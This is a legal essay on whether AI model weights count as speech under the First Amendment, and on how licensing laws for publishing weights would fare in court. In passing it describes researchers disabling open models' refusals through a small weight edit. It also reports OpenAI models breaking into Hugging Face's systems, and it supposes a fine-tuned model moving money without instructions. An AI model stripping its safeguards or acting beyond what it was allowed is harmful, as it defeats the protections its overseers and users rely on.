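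The Supreme Court has never decided whether computer code or model weights are speech. Lower courts have considered whether code is speech in cases about encryption software, a program for decrypting DVDs, and files for 3D-printing guns.

### What the code cases decided

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, the text of a program as a programmer writes it. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish either. Bernstein sued. During the case, President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, so the appeals court reviewed that department's export rules.

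In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". A computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, so programmers write source code partly for each other. Bernstein's code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing component.

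The government replied that it was controlling what the code did, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. Fletcher answered that code did not lose its protection just because it had some functionality. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech. The panel struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a restriction that stops expression before publication.

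The ruling is not binding anywhere. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, less than five months later, Chief Judge Hug (1999) ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government then loosened its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. Judges still cite Fletcher's reasoning when they find it persuasive, but a judge in California or Washington state, where Meta and Amazon have their headquarters, is free to ignore it.

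Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further than Fletcher. It held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people also cannot read. They thought a court should consider what the code does only at the next step, when it weighs the government's reasons under intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules would pass that test. *Junger* binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

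*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is less favorable to developers. Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be speech, since a programmer can learn from either, but it still upheld an order against posting DeCSS. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the act targeted the program's ability to make a computer unlock a disc, which the court did not regard as speech.

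When an earlier order made Corley take the program down, he linked to other websites that offered it. The Second Circuit also upheld a ban on those links, treating a link as partly expression and partly a means of delivering the file. *Corley* binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, so it would matter to Hugging Face, which is based in New York.

The D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies, reasoned similarly in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), another dispute over the copyright act. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) recounts that the government conceded that code is expressive if someone writes it for others to read. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and still sided with the government. Civil-liberties groups often summarize this line of cases as "code is speech", which is roughly right about whether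 the First Amendment covers code but misleading about who won.

### A stricter rule from the Third Circuit

In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, made it harder to establish that the First Amendment covers computer code. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to send unlicensed residents code that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. The company argued that all computer code is protected expression.

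In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause held that code can be protected speech, but that whoever claims the protection must show that the particular use the law burdens involves communicating ideas. A court should look at the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. Krause thought *Junger* was wrong to compare code to a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use. She preferred to compare code to aeronautical charts, which contain plenty of information but have been treated by courts as tools, like a compass.

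The company lost because its complaint had not explained what was in its technical files or how people used them, and it refused the trial judge's invitation to add that information. Krause did not hold that gun files are unprotected, although some of the coverage made the decision sound broader than it was. A developer suing in New Jersey over a ban on weights would be wise to name the researchers who study its models in its complaint and describe what they have learned.

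In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), ask the Supreme Court to settle the conflict with *Junger*. They say that the Sixth Circuit considers what code does only after finding that the First Amendment applies, while the Third Circuit considers it when deciding whether the First Amendment applies at all. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Court told New Jersey in September to respond by 26 October. A single justice can prompt such a request, so it does not mean that the Court will take the case.

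### The case against covering weights

None of these cases involved model weights, and several scholars think weights are much further from speech than source code is. The basic argument comes from Rozenshtein (2024), who argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly make a machine do something. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code for a small model, but even an expert would see only a list of numbers in its weights.

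Rozenshtein also borrows an objection to *Junger* from another law professor, Orin Kerr. If code is speech because it conveys information about itself, then so is everything else. Letting someone take a new padlock apart may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make selling padlocks speech.

In 2024 Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield defended SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, in the Lawfare essay *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They add that no person writes weights, because an automated training process sets them, and conclude that weights fail a test the Supreme Court has used for expressive conduct such as flag burning. Under that test, the person acting must intend a particular message that the audience is likely to understand. They also argue that a safety rule restricts weights because of what they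 do, not because of any idea they might express.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the First Amendment to cover the algorithms that engineers write to train and run a model, since engineers read, discuss and teach them, but not the weights that training produces. They compare weights to object code and suggest that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in *Bernstein*. But the panel said in a footnote that it had no opinion on object code, because Bernstein's case did not involve any. The Second Circuit later held in *Corley* that the First Amendment covers object code, so the comparison helps the government less than Mark and Scher suppose. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, reach a similar conclusion about weights. They class the release of weights as conduct, arguing that people do not use weights to communicate with each other.

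The authorship argument is probably the weakest of these. Photographs are speech even though the photographer does not set each pixel. The Supreme Court also does not always require speech to convey a particular message. In *Hurley* (1995), which let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay group, the Court noted that requiring one would leave Jackson Pollock's paintings unprotected.

The argument that safety rules concern only what weights do is better, but under most of the precedents it affects how strictly a court reviews the rules, not whether weights are speech. The Second Circuit found that DeCSS was speech, then applied intermediate scrutiny because the copyright act was aimed at what DeCSS did. Only under the Third Circuit's approach could the function of weights keep them outside the First Amendment altogether.

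The remaining argument, about how people use weights, is harder for a developer to answer. Bernstein wrote Snuffle to make a point to other cryptographers, who could see it by reading the code, whereas someone who downloads Kimi K3 usually wants to run it.

### What interpretability research changes

A developer could respond that interpretability researchers do study weights, to try to work out how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. The Lawfare essay acknowledged this work in 2024 but played it down, saying that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting one medium-sized model.

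Even then, researchers could learn specific things from open models. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that each model's refusals of harmful requests depended largely on a single pattern in its internal activity. They could switch the refusals off with a small edit to the weights. They needed the weights to do this, and they could show other researchers the result by making an edited model. Work like this makes it hard to argue that nobody can get any meaning out of weights. Rozenshtein made the more careful claim that people cannot understand a model without running it or using sophisticated computational analysis.

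The First Amendment can also protect material that people need a tool to read. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, points out that it protects what CD-ROMs and fibre-optic cables carry, even though nobody can read the etchings or pulses by eye.

Weights differ from a CD in an important way, though. Software that decodes a CD recovers a song that somebody put there, while an interpretability researcher who analyses a model discovers how it works, which in most cases is not information that anybody put there for others to find. In this respect weights are more like a biological specimen, or Kerr's padlock, than a coded message. The First Amendment protects a paper about a virus, but a law against mailing samples of the virus would not normally raise a free-speech problem.

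The comparison with a specimen is imperfect because weights are information, while a virus sample is also physical material. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of pharmacies' records on which drugs doctors prescribed, and remarked that creating and spreading information is speech. A developer would certainly quote that remark, but Krause discounted it in the gun-file case because the Court had not needed it to reach its decision. Rozenshtein replies that even if scientific data is protected, people mainly use weights to run a model.

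Interpretability therefore helps a developer most as evidence of how the weights are used. A university that publishes a model with its training data and intermediate versions, so that others can study how the model learned, has a good claim that it is communicating with fellow scientists. That claim is weaker for a company that releases weights so that businesses can build cheaper chatbots. Judges may also be wary of making readability the test, because an unchanged file could then become speech when the tools improved. Arditi's result is also awkward for developers, because the edit that helped researchers understand refusals can also remove a model's safeguards.

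### Weights as a record of editorial choices

Paradis makes a more ambitious argument, which does not depend on anyone reading the weights. He distinguishes instructions from data. The algorithms that run a model are instructions, and he accepts that courts should apply only intermediate scrutiny to most rules about them. The weights of a language model are data that represent a large body of human writing, which people choose with some care. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. He notes that Chinese regulators review training data and test models' answers to make sure the models express approved ideas. He concludes that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

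Atkinson and colleagues also argue that models are not code, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think the code cases do not apply to models, and that a model's outputs are mostly not speech because the model does not intend to communicate. Paradis avoids this difficulty by relying on the intentions of the people who built the model.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court decision on Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or rank users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws applied to. As guidance, a majority also explained that a company engages in expression when it compiles and arranges other people's posts in a feed, even if algorithms do much of the arranging. Barthold applies this to chatbots, arguing that an AI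 company makes editorial choices like a newspaper's when it chooses the training data, the goals of later training and the subjects on which the model should refuse to help.

The comparison to Facebook's selection of posts works better for a chatbot than for a file of weights. Facebook's users see the posts it has selected, and in *Moody* the Court described the protected activity as "presenting a curated compilation". People who download weights do not see the training texts. Many choices behind a model also have little to do with opinion. For example, a developer may add more mathematics to the training data because it improves the model's reasoning.

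Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised another difficulty in *Moody* when she questioned whether any human makes an expressive choice if a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Her separate opinion isn't binding, but the majority needed her vote for its guidance about feeds. Barthold thinks her suggestion is wrong and complains that several judges have treated it as settled law, including a Ninth Circuit panel in a 2025 case about social media feeds.

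The government might also argue, less convincingly, that a ban on publishing weights leaves the developer's editorial choices alone, since the developer can still train whatever model it likes and sell access to it. But a law that let a publisher run a reading room and forbade it to sell books would still burden the publisher's speech.

The editorial argument looks strong for some models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a derivative of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to answer questions that the Chinese original avoided or met with the Communist Party's official line. Perplexity changed the weights to change the model's answers about politics, then gave the weights away under a name that expressed the same political message. Bernstein similarly wrote Snuffle partly to mock rules that controlled encryption but not the components from which anyone could make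 it. Rozenshtein himself accepts that the First Amendment applies when someone distributes weights to convey a message, such as opposition to AI regulation.

Even so, Paradis moves too quickly from First Amendment coverage to strict scrutiny. Florida and Texas wanted to change the mix of opinions on social media, but a legislature worried about hacking or pandemics could restrict weights without regard to a model's opinions. *Corley* and *Green* suggest that courts would then apply intermediate scrutiny.

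### The right to receive a model's answers

Barthold's other argument is that people have a right to receive a chatbot's answers, whether or not a human wrote them. The Supreme Court has often held that the First Amendment protects readers and listeners as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it overturned a bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop, because a seller liable for every book would stock fewer, and the public would lose access to lawful ones.

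Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He argues that a model's answers are not its developer's speech, because the model can produce almost any text, including things the developer has never thought of and would reject. They are not the user's speech either, because the user asked in order to hear something new. Salib would still give AI outputs some protection. Where people want to listen to a speaker who has no First Amendment rights, he would require the government to have a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason for interfering. Where people use a model as a tool for producing their own speech, he would apply intermediate scrutiny. He thinks a safety law should usually survive these tests, but a law against criticism of the government would not.

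The best-known court ruling on chatbot outputs slightly favours the sceptics. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM) after her teenage son killed himself. The company asked Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The ruling did not concern weights, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed it.

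Even if Barthold is right about a model's answers, the developer still has to show that protection for the answers extends to the weights. Rozenshtein offers one way to do this. He thinks a video game's object code is not itself speech, but he concedes that the government could not ban the game's sale, because players need the code to experience the game. In 2024 he thought this argument would rarely help with AI, because most people used closed models or reached a model through the cloud, and so did not need the weights.

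That reply seems less persuasive for open models. Many people who use them through the cloud rely on inference providers, which usually have the weights because the developer published them. A ban on publishing could therefore cut off people who never download the weights themselves. The government would answer that these people could use a closed model instead. That would work for most questions, but closed models refuse some requests, as Hugging Face found after its break-in in July. Users who want to keep their conversations off other companies' servers may find no closed substitute.

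### TikTok and foreign models

The Supreme Court's most recent major ruling on foreign technology and speech is *TikTok v. Garland*, from January 2025. Congress had passed a law barring American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated their right to speak. The Court upheld the law in an unsigned opinion without dissents.

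The justices assumed, without deciding, that a law about who owns an app burdens speech, and they applied intermediate scrutiny. In their view, the law had a justification unrelated to what people said on TikTok, which was to stop the Chinese government from collecting sensitive data about 170 million American users. The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. The Court did not rely on this argument because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law over the data alone. It emphasised that its ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis.

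A lower court might well use the same method in a case about weights. Judges often prefer to avoid difficult constitutional questions, so they could assume that the First Amendment covers weights and go straight to intermediate scrutiny. The government would also cite the latitude the justices gave Congress on national security.

But the justification for the TikTok law does not fit a downloaded model. TikTok continuously collected data from users' phones, while K3 can run without sending Moonshot anything. The ruling, which is the closest precedent, supports a ban on Moonshot's own chatbot service much better than a ban on the weights, because people who use the chatbot send their questions to Moonshot's machines.

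The government would need another reason to restrict the weights. A claim that a Chinese model contained hidden flaws would concern what the model does, so courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. If officials said instead that Chinese models spread Beijing's view of Taiwan, they would be objecting to content. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, and *Lamont* would be a serious obstacle.

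Moonshot could not easily bring the case itself, because foreign companies acting abroad have no First Amendment rights. American hosts and users would have to sue over their own right to receive the model. Salib's "bona fide" test would matter most in such a suit. The phrase comes from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. Barthold relies on *Lamont* instead. *Lamont* seems the closer precedent, because downloading a file from China is more like receiving a magazine from China than admitting a visitor. *Mandel* also involved immigration, over which the government has unusually wide powers.

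### A broad ban and a narrow ban compared

The first of two hypothetical federal laws forbids anyone in the United States to publish the weights of a model with more than a trillion parameters, which would include a model the size of K3. The second forbids publishing a model of any size if tests have shown that it gives people substantial help in making a biological weapon. Both would stop publication in advance, so they would also face procedural requirements under the rules on prior restraint, which are not discussed here.

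If the First Amendment does not cover weights, both laws survive easily. Congress could rationally believe that larger models tend to be more dangerous.

If the First Amendment does cover model weights, the size ban would probably face intermediate scrutiny, because a parameter count has nothing to do with the content of a model's output. (Paradis would apply strict scrutiny here too.) The government has an important interest in preventing cyberattacks and pandemics, but as Atkinson and colleagues explain, it must also show that the harms are real and that the law will reduce them directly and materially.

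A model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The ban would block a very large model that was good at translation but useless for hacking, while permitting a smaller, more capable one released a year later. A developer might also avoid the ban by compressing a model to just under the limit. The government's own hacking tests would not help its case much either, because K3 was well behind the best closed models despite its size.

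The government's best reply is that anyone can check a model's size before release, whereas tests for dangerous abilities are slow and unreliable. A court inclined to defer on national security might accept this, because intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive rule. Still, on present evidence, the size ban seems more likely to fail intermediate scrutiny than to survive it. It would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny, because testing is an obvious and less restrictive alternative.

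The bioweapons ban fits its purpose much better, but it might face the harder test. A language model helps someone make a weapon largely by producing text, and a law that depends on the subject of the text looks like a restriction on content. A court could instead follow *Corley* and say that the law concerns only what the model does. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court treated a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups as a restriction on content where the advice took the form of speech. It therefore required more than intermediate scrutiny, but still upheld the ban.

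The bioweapons ban would also have a good chance of surviving. Few interests are more compelling than preventing a mass killing, so a challenger would focus on the details, such as what the tests measure. The Lawfare essay describes a hypothetical test in which experts try to make a model design a new bioweapon. A model that did so would add to the danger. A model that only repeated a textbook, or matched a model anyone could already download, would add little, and the government would struggle to show that suppressing it made anyone safer. The law should therefore compare what people can do with the model against what they can do without it.

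If the developer can retrain the model without the dangerous biology and show that the ability does not easily return, a permanent ban on that model would restrict more than necessary. A law that allowed release once the retrained model passed a second test would be easier to defend.

The Lawfare essay makes a stronger claim. It suggests that even if weights or outputs are expressive, dangerous capabilities of this sort would almost certainly fall into categories of speech that the government may restrict, such as speech integral to a crime or speech that materially assists foreign terrorists. That may be true of someone who sends a model to a terrorist group, but it is doubtful for a developer who publishes weights for the whole world with no crime in mind, since the law in *Holder* applied to people who knowingly worked with particular groups. The essay's comparison with a burn ban is more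 useful. In a dry year a state may forbid all outdoor fires, even though this stops protesters from burning effigies, because its purpose is to prevent wildfires and not to suppress the protest.

Whether weights are speech therefore matters much more to the size ban than to the bioweapons ban. The size ban is probably lawful if weights are not speech and probably unlawful if they are. The bioweapons ban could well survive either way if the government has good test results.

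## What a licensing law would need to survive in court

A well-justified ban on publishing weights can still fail in court because of its procedure. Congress would probably enforce a size ban or a bioweapons ban through licensing. A developer would submit a model, and an official or an approved tester would decide whether the weights may go online. If publishing weights is speech, this licensing requirement is a prior restraint, which US courts distrust more than almost any other kind of speech law.

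Courts presume that a prior restraint, which blocks speech before publication, is unconstitutional unless the government can show otherwise. They do so partly because a licensing official can keep an article from ever appearing, while a government that prosecutes a newspaper must prove its case in court after readers have seen the article. Officials also have a reason to refuse too much, since they risk blame for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something harmless. With most speech, the government can punish people after publication instead. That works poorly for open weights, because the files can't be recalled after release.

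### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on it, had leaked. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *Times*, and then the *Washington Post*, from publishing it. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers. The unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying an injunction. All nine justices also wrote separately, so the case set no agreed test. Lawyers most often cite Justice Stewart, who would have allowed an injunction only if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

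The government could easily show that damage from published weights is irreparable. It would have more trouble showing that the damage is "direct" and "immediate", since a model does harm only after someone downloads it, attempts an attack and succeeds. But several justices also stressed that Congress had never authorised injunctions of this kind, and a licensing statute would provide that authorisation.

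Eight years later, a statute enabled the government to stop a publication. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced together roughly how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design no matter who produces it and expressly allows injunctions. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), federal trial judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, and that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war.

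The magazine appealed. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter containing much of the information in Morland's article, and a newspaper in Madison printed it before the appeals court ruled. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. The injunction had lasted about six months.

*Progressive* is the government's most useful precedent on dangerous technical material, but it is weak because no higher court reviewed it. It also suggests that a refusal to license weights might end if a Chinese laboratory published an equally capable model, since the American developer could then argue that the restraint no longer prevented anything. A Chinese laboratory could do so soon after the first refusal, given that Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead of Amazon's Ergo.

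### The *Freedman* safeguards

*New York Times* and *Progressive* concerned court orders against particular publications. The leading case on licensing is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman was convicted for showing a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors, although the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because of the board's procedure. If the board refused a film, the exhibitor had to sue and persuade a judge that the film was lawful, and the judge had no deadline for ruling.

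The Court held that the censor must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. In court, the censor must prove that it may lawfully suppress the film. Until the judge rules, officials may hold the film back only to preserve the status quo, and only for the shortest time that allows a sound decision. The judge must also rule promptly.

Later cases suggest what "short" means. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Court rejected a Chicago procedure that could take 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court. Three years later, in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs*, it upheld a customs law by reading into it deadlines of 14 days for officials to start a case and 60 days for the trial court to decide it. Testing a frontier model is harder than reviewing a film, so a court might allow more time, but an open-ended review would be difficult to defend.

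*Freedman* may not apply to every licence for weights, even if weights are speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require *Freedman*'s safeguards for a permit to hold large gatherings in a park, because the permit did not depend on what people said there. The city needed only clear standards and a decision that a court could effectively review. A licence based on a model's size would resemble the park permit, while one based on a model's answers about viruses would be closer to film censorship. Officials would reply that they were measuring what the model does. The bioweapons rule might therefore need the more demanding procedure, even though it is easier to justify. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion applied *Freedman* to encryption licences.

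The government could also rely on *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for sexually oriented businesses. The leading opinion, which only three justices joined, did not require the city to start the lawsuit, partly because a business that needs a licence to operate has a strong incentive to sue. A company that has spent heavily on training a model also has that incentive, but a university laboratory has much less of one.

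### Clear standards, notice and a hearing

Due process would constrain a licensing law even if weights were not speech. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. A law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. Before officials take away a protected interest, they must normally give the person affected notice of their reasons and a chance to respond.

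Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, expects procedural claims to matter more than the other constitutional claims a developer might make outside the First Amendment. He concludes that the government must define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A developer's right to a licence depends on the statute's wording. If the statute says officials *shall* approve any model that passes certain tests, a developer whose model passes has a right to the licence, and officials need a fair procedure to withhold it. If it says only that officials *may* approve a model, the developer can hope for a licence but has little claim to one.

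National security does not remove these rights. President Obama ordered an American company with Chinese owners to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, though the government could keep its classified evidence secret. An American developer would have at least as good a claim, so a licensing agency could not simply send a letter like Lutnick's in June, which by Anthropic's account gave no details of the security concern.

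In a real emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as when a city seizes spoiled food. A short pause on an upload fits this exception well, because the developer can still publish if it wins the hearing.

### Vagle's case for building the safeguards in anyway

Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

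A licensing statute should include the *Freedman* safeguards, even if courts might not require them. Without them, the statute would depend on every court finding that weights fall outside the First Amendment or that the licence resembles a park permit. The *Junger* and *Defense Distributed* courts already disagree about First Amendment protection for code. A challenger would not have to wait for a refusal before suing. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge a licensing law for news racks without applying for a licence, because the law gave the mayor too much discretion. One early lawsuit might therefore lead a court to suspend the whole licensing system before any release had been blocked.

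The safeguards also protect against political abuse. An agency that can delay a model indefinitely can delay it because its answers annoy the president, without ever disclosing that reason.

These safeguards have drawbacks, though. If weights are not speech, the government would be accepting a burden of proof that the First Amendment does not impose. A judge with no technical training might also allow the release of a dangerous model. A developer loses some weeks of business to a delay, while a mistaken release is permanent. That difference is a good argument for an automatic hold while a court decides, which *Freedman* permits, but a weaker argument for leaving out the court.

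### The proposals in Congress

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal approval for advanced AI systems. Their bill would have kept these systems out of interstate commerce until they met safety criteria, under a testing programme led by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the programme's purpose as supplying Congress with data for later oversight, which is a weak reason to give a court for stopping a publication.

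The proposals of late 2026 target dangerous models more directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte first proposed in July. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

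In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The draft would let the government block a model only through a federal court and only for a foreseeable and imminent risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

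| Proposal | Who tests | What stops a release | Starting position for open weights | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failing federal safety standards, or a block by the Commerce Secretary | Tests first, liability afterwards | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lack of approval | Forbidden until approved | Stay in force |
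| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A government block; no binding federal safety standards | Allowed unless blocked | Stay in force |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that register with Commerce | A court order that Commerce has requested | Allowed unless a court forbids it | Partly overridden |

Another Senate draft, which negotiators were discussing in September, would let the federal government block unsafe models and would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

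None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but that most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, its standards would not take effect until the middle of 2028. On present trends, developers will have released open models as capable as today's best closed ones about a year before that.

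### What FRONTIER would ask of an open developer

What the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers depends heavily on its definitions. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing weights. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" when the release makes a new risk assessment necessary. A company that had sold access to a model for six months and then decided to publish its weights could not simply rely on its earlier paperwork.

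The FRONTIER Act would require most developers to publish a report on a model's capabilities, intended uses and risks before or when they deploy it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A duty to publish a report alongside the weights raises far fewer prior-restraint problems than a duty to get permission, because the developer controls the timing.

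Very large developers would also need an assessment from a licensed independent verification organisation. A developer is in this group if, over three years, it and its affiliates had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Amazon and Meta would almost certainly need the assessment, but a start-up that published an equally dangerous model would not. A court might see this difference as sensible relief for small firms or as evidence that the law does not fit its purpose.

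Assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This test is better for open models than a pure safety test because it counts the value of open research and cheaper services. But it is also vague. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about how much benefit would offset a small chance of a pandemic, and a developer could hardly predict the result before paying to train the model.

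The text partly addresses that by requiring the regulator to write its rules through public notice and comment, which Commerce can skip when it uses its export powers. Developers could object to a draft rule and sue over the final one. *Congress moves at tech pace* described the July version as mainly a "visibility bill" that also includes an emergency power.

### SAFE and the fear about derivatives

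Of SAFE and MONITOR, only MONITOR makes approval a condition of every release, according to Hashim and colleagues' comparison. Defenders of open models worry that SAFE would end open release by licensing it and by making developers liable for derivatives, but the licensing worry is somewhat overstated. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises due process and describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". That wording is close to Justice Stewart's in *New York Times*, which would help the government in court.

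For developers of open weights, the standards could still have much the same effect as a licence, because these developers can't withdraw a model once they have published its weights. They have to be sure before release that it meets the standards, whereas a company that sells access to a model can withdraw it if it turns out to miss one.

The worry about liability is more serious. Hashim and colleagues write that SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. "Unintended" suggests accidents, such as the July incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The word fits less well when a criminal removes a model's safeguards and tells it to attack a hospital, because the criminal intended the attack. If courts read it that way, SAFE would not make the developer of an open-weight model liable for every misuse.

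Liability for accidents could be enough to deter developers from releasing open weights. Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open model to manage its customers' accounts, and the model starts moving money without instructions. The original developer cannot see the company's logs, patch the copy or switch it off. If the altered copy still counts as the developer's own model, the developer would be liable for changes made by people it has never met, and large companies would probably stop publishing capable weights. If it counts as the small company's model, open release could continue much as before.

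Dean Ball's draft statute takes the second approach, treating anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model as the developer of the result. This protects the original developer, but it puts obligations on people with few resources. FRONTIER's July text might do something similar by accident. It counts the original training run towards the compute of a fine-tuned model, so a student who slightly altered an open model above the threshold could arguably become a "frontier developer" and have to publish a report. Congress could avoid both problems by holding the original developer responsible only for harms from flaws already present when it released the weights.

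### MONITOR against the *Freedman* safeguards

Of the proposals, MONITOR is the closest to a pure licensing scheme. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the administration's current voluntary system. If courts treated weights like films, making that system compulsory would trigger all of the procedural safeguards in *Freedman*.

The most obvious difficulty is the burden of proof. Requiring approval makes the developer show that its model is acceptable, whereas *Freedman* puts the burden on the government. MONITOR would be more likely to survive if the developer only had to submit the model for testing, and the regulator then had to prove to a judge that publication was too dangerous. The government has some hope of keeping the burden on large companies under *FW/PBS*.

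*Freedman* also requires a fixed time limit on the whole approval process, including any wait for a private tester. Without a limit, a developer that hears nothing has to keep waiting unless the law treats silence as consent. A tester's delay keeps the weights offline just as an official's would.

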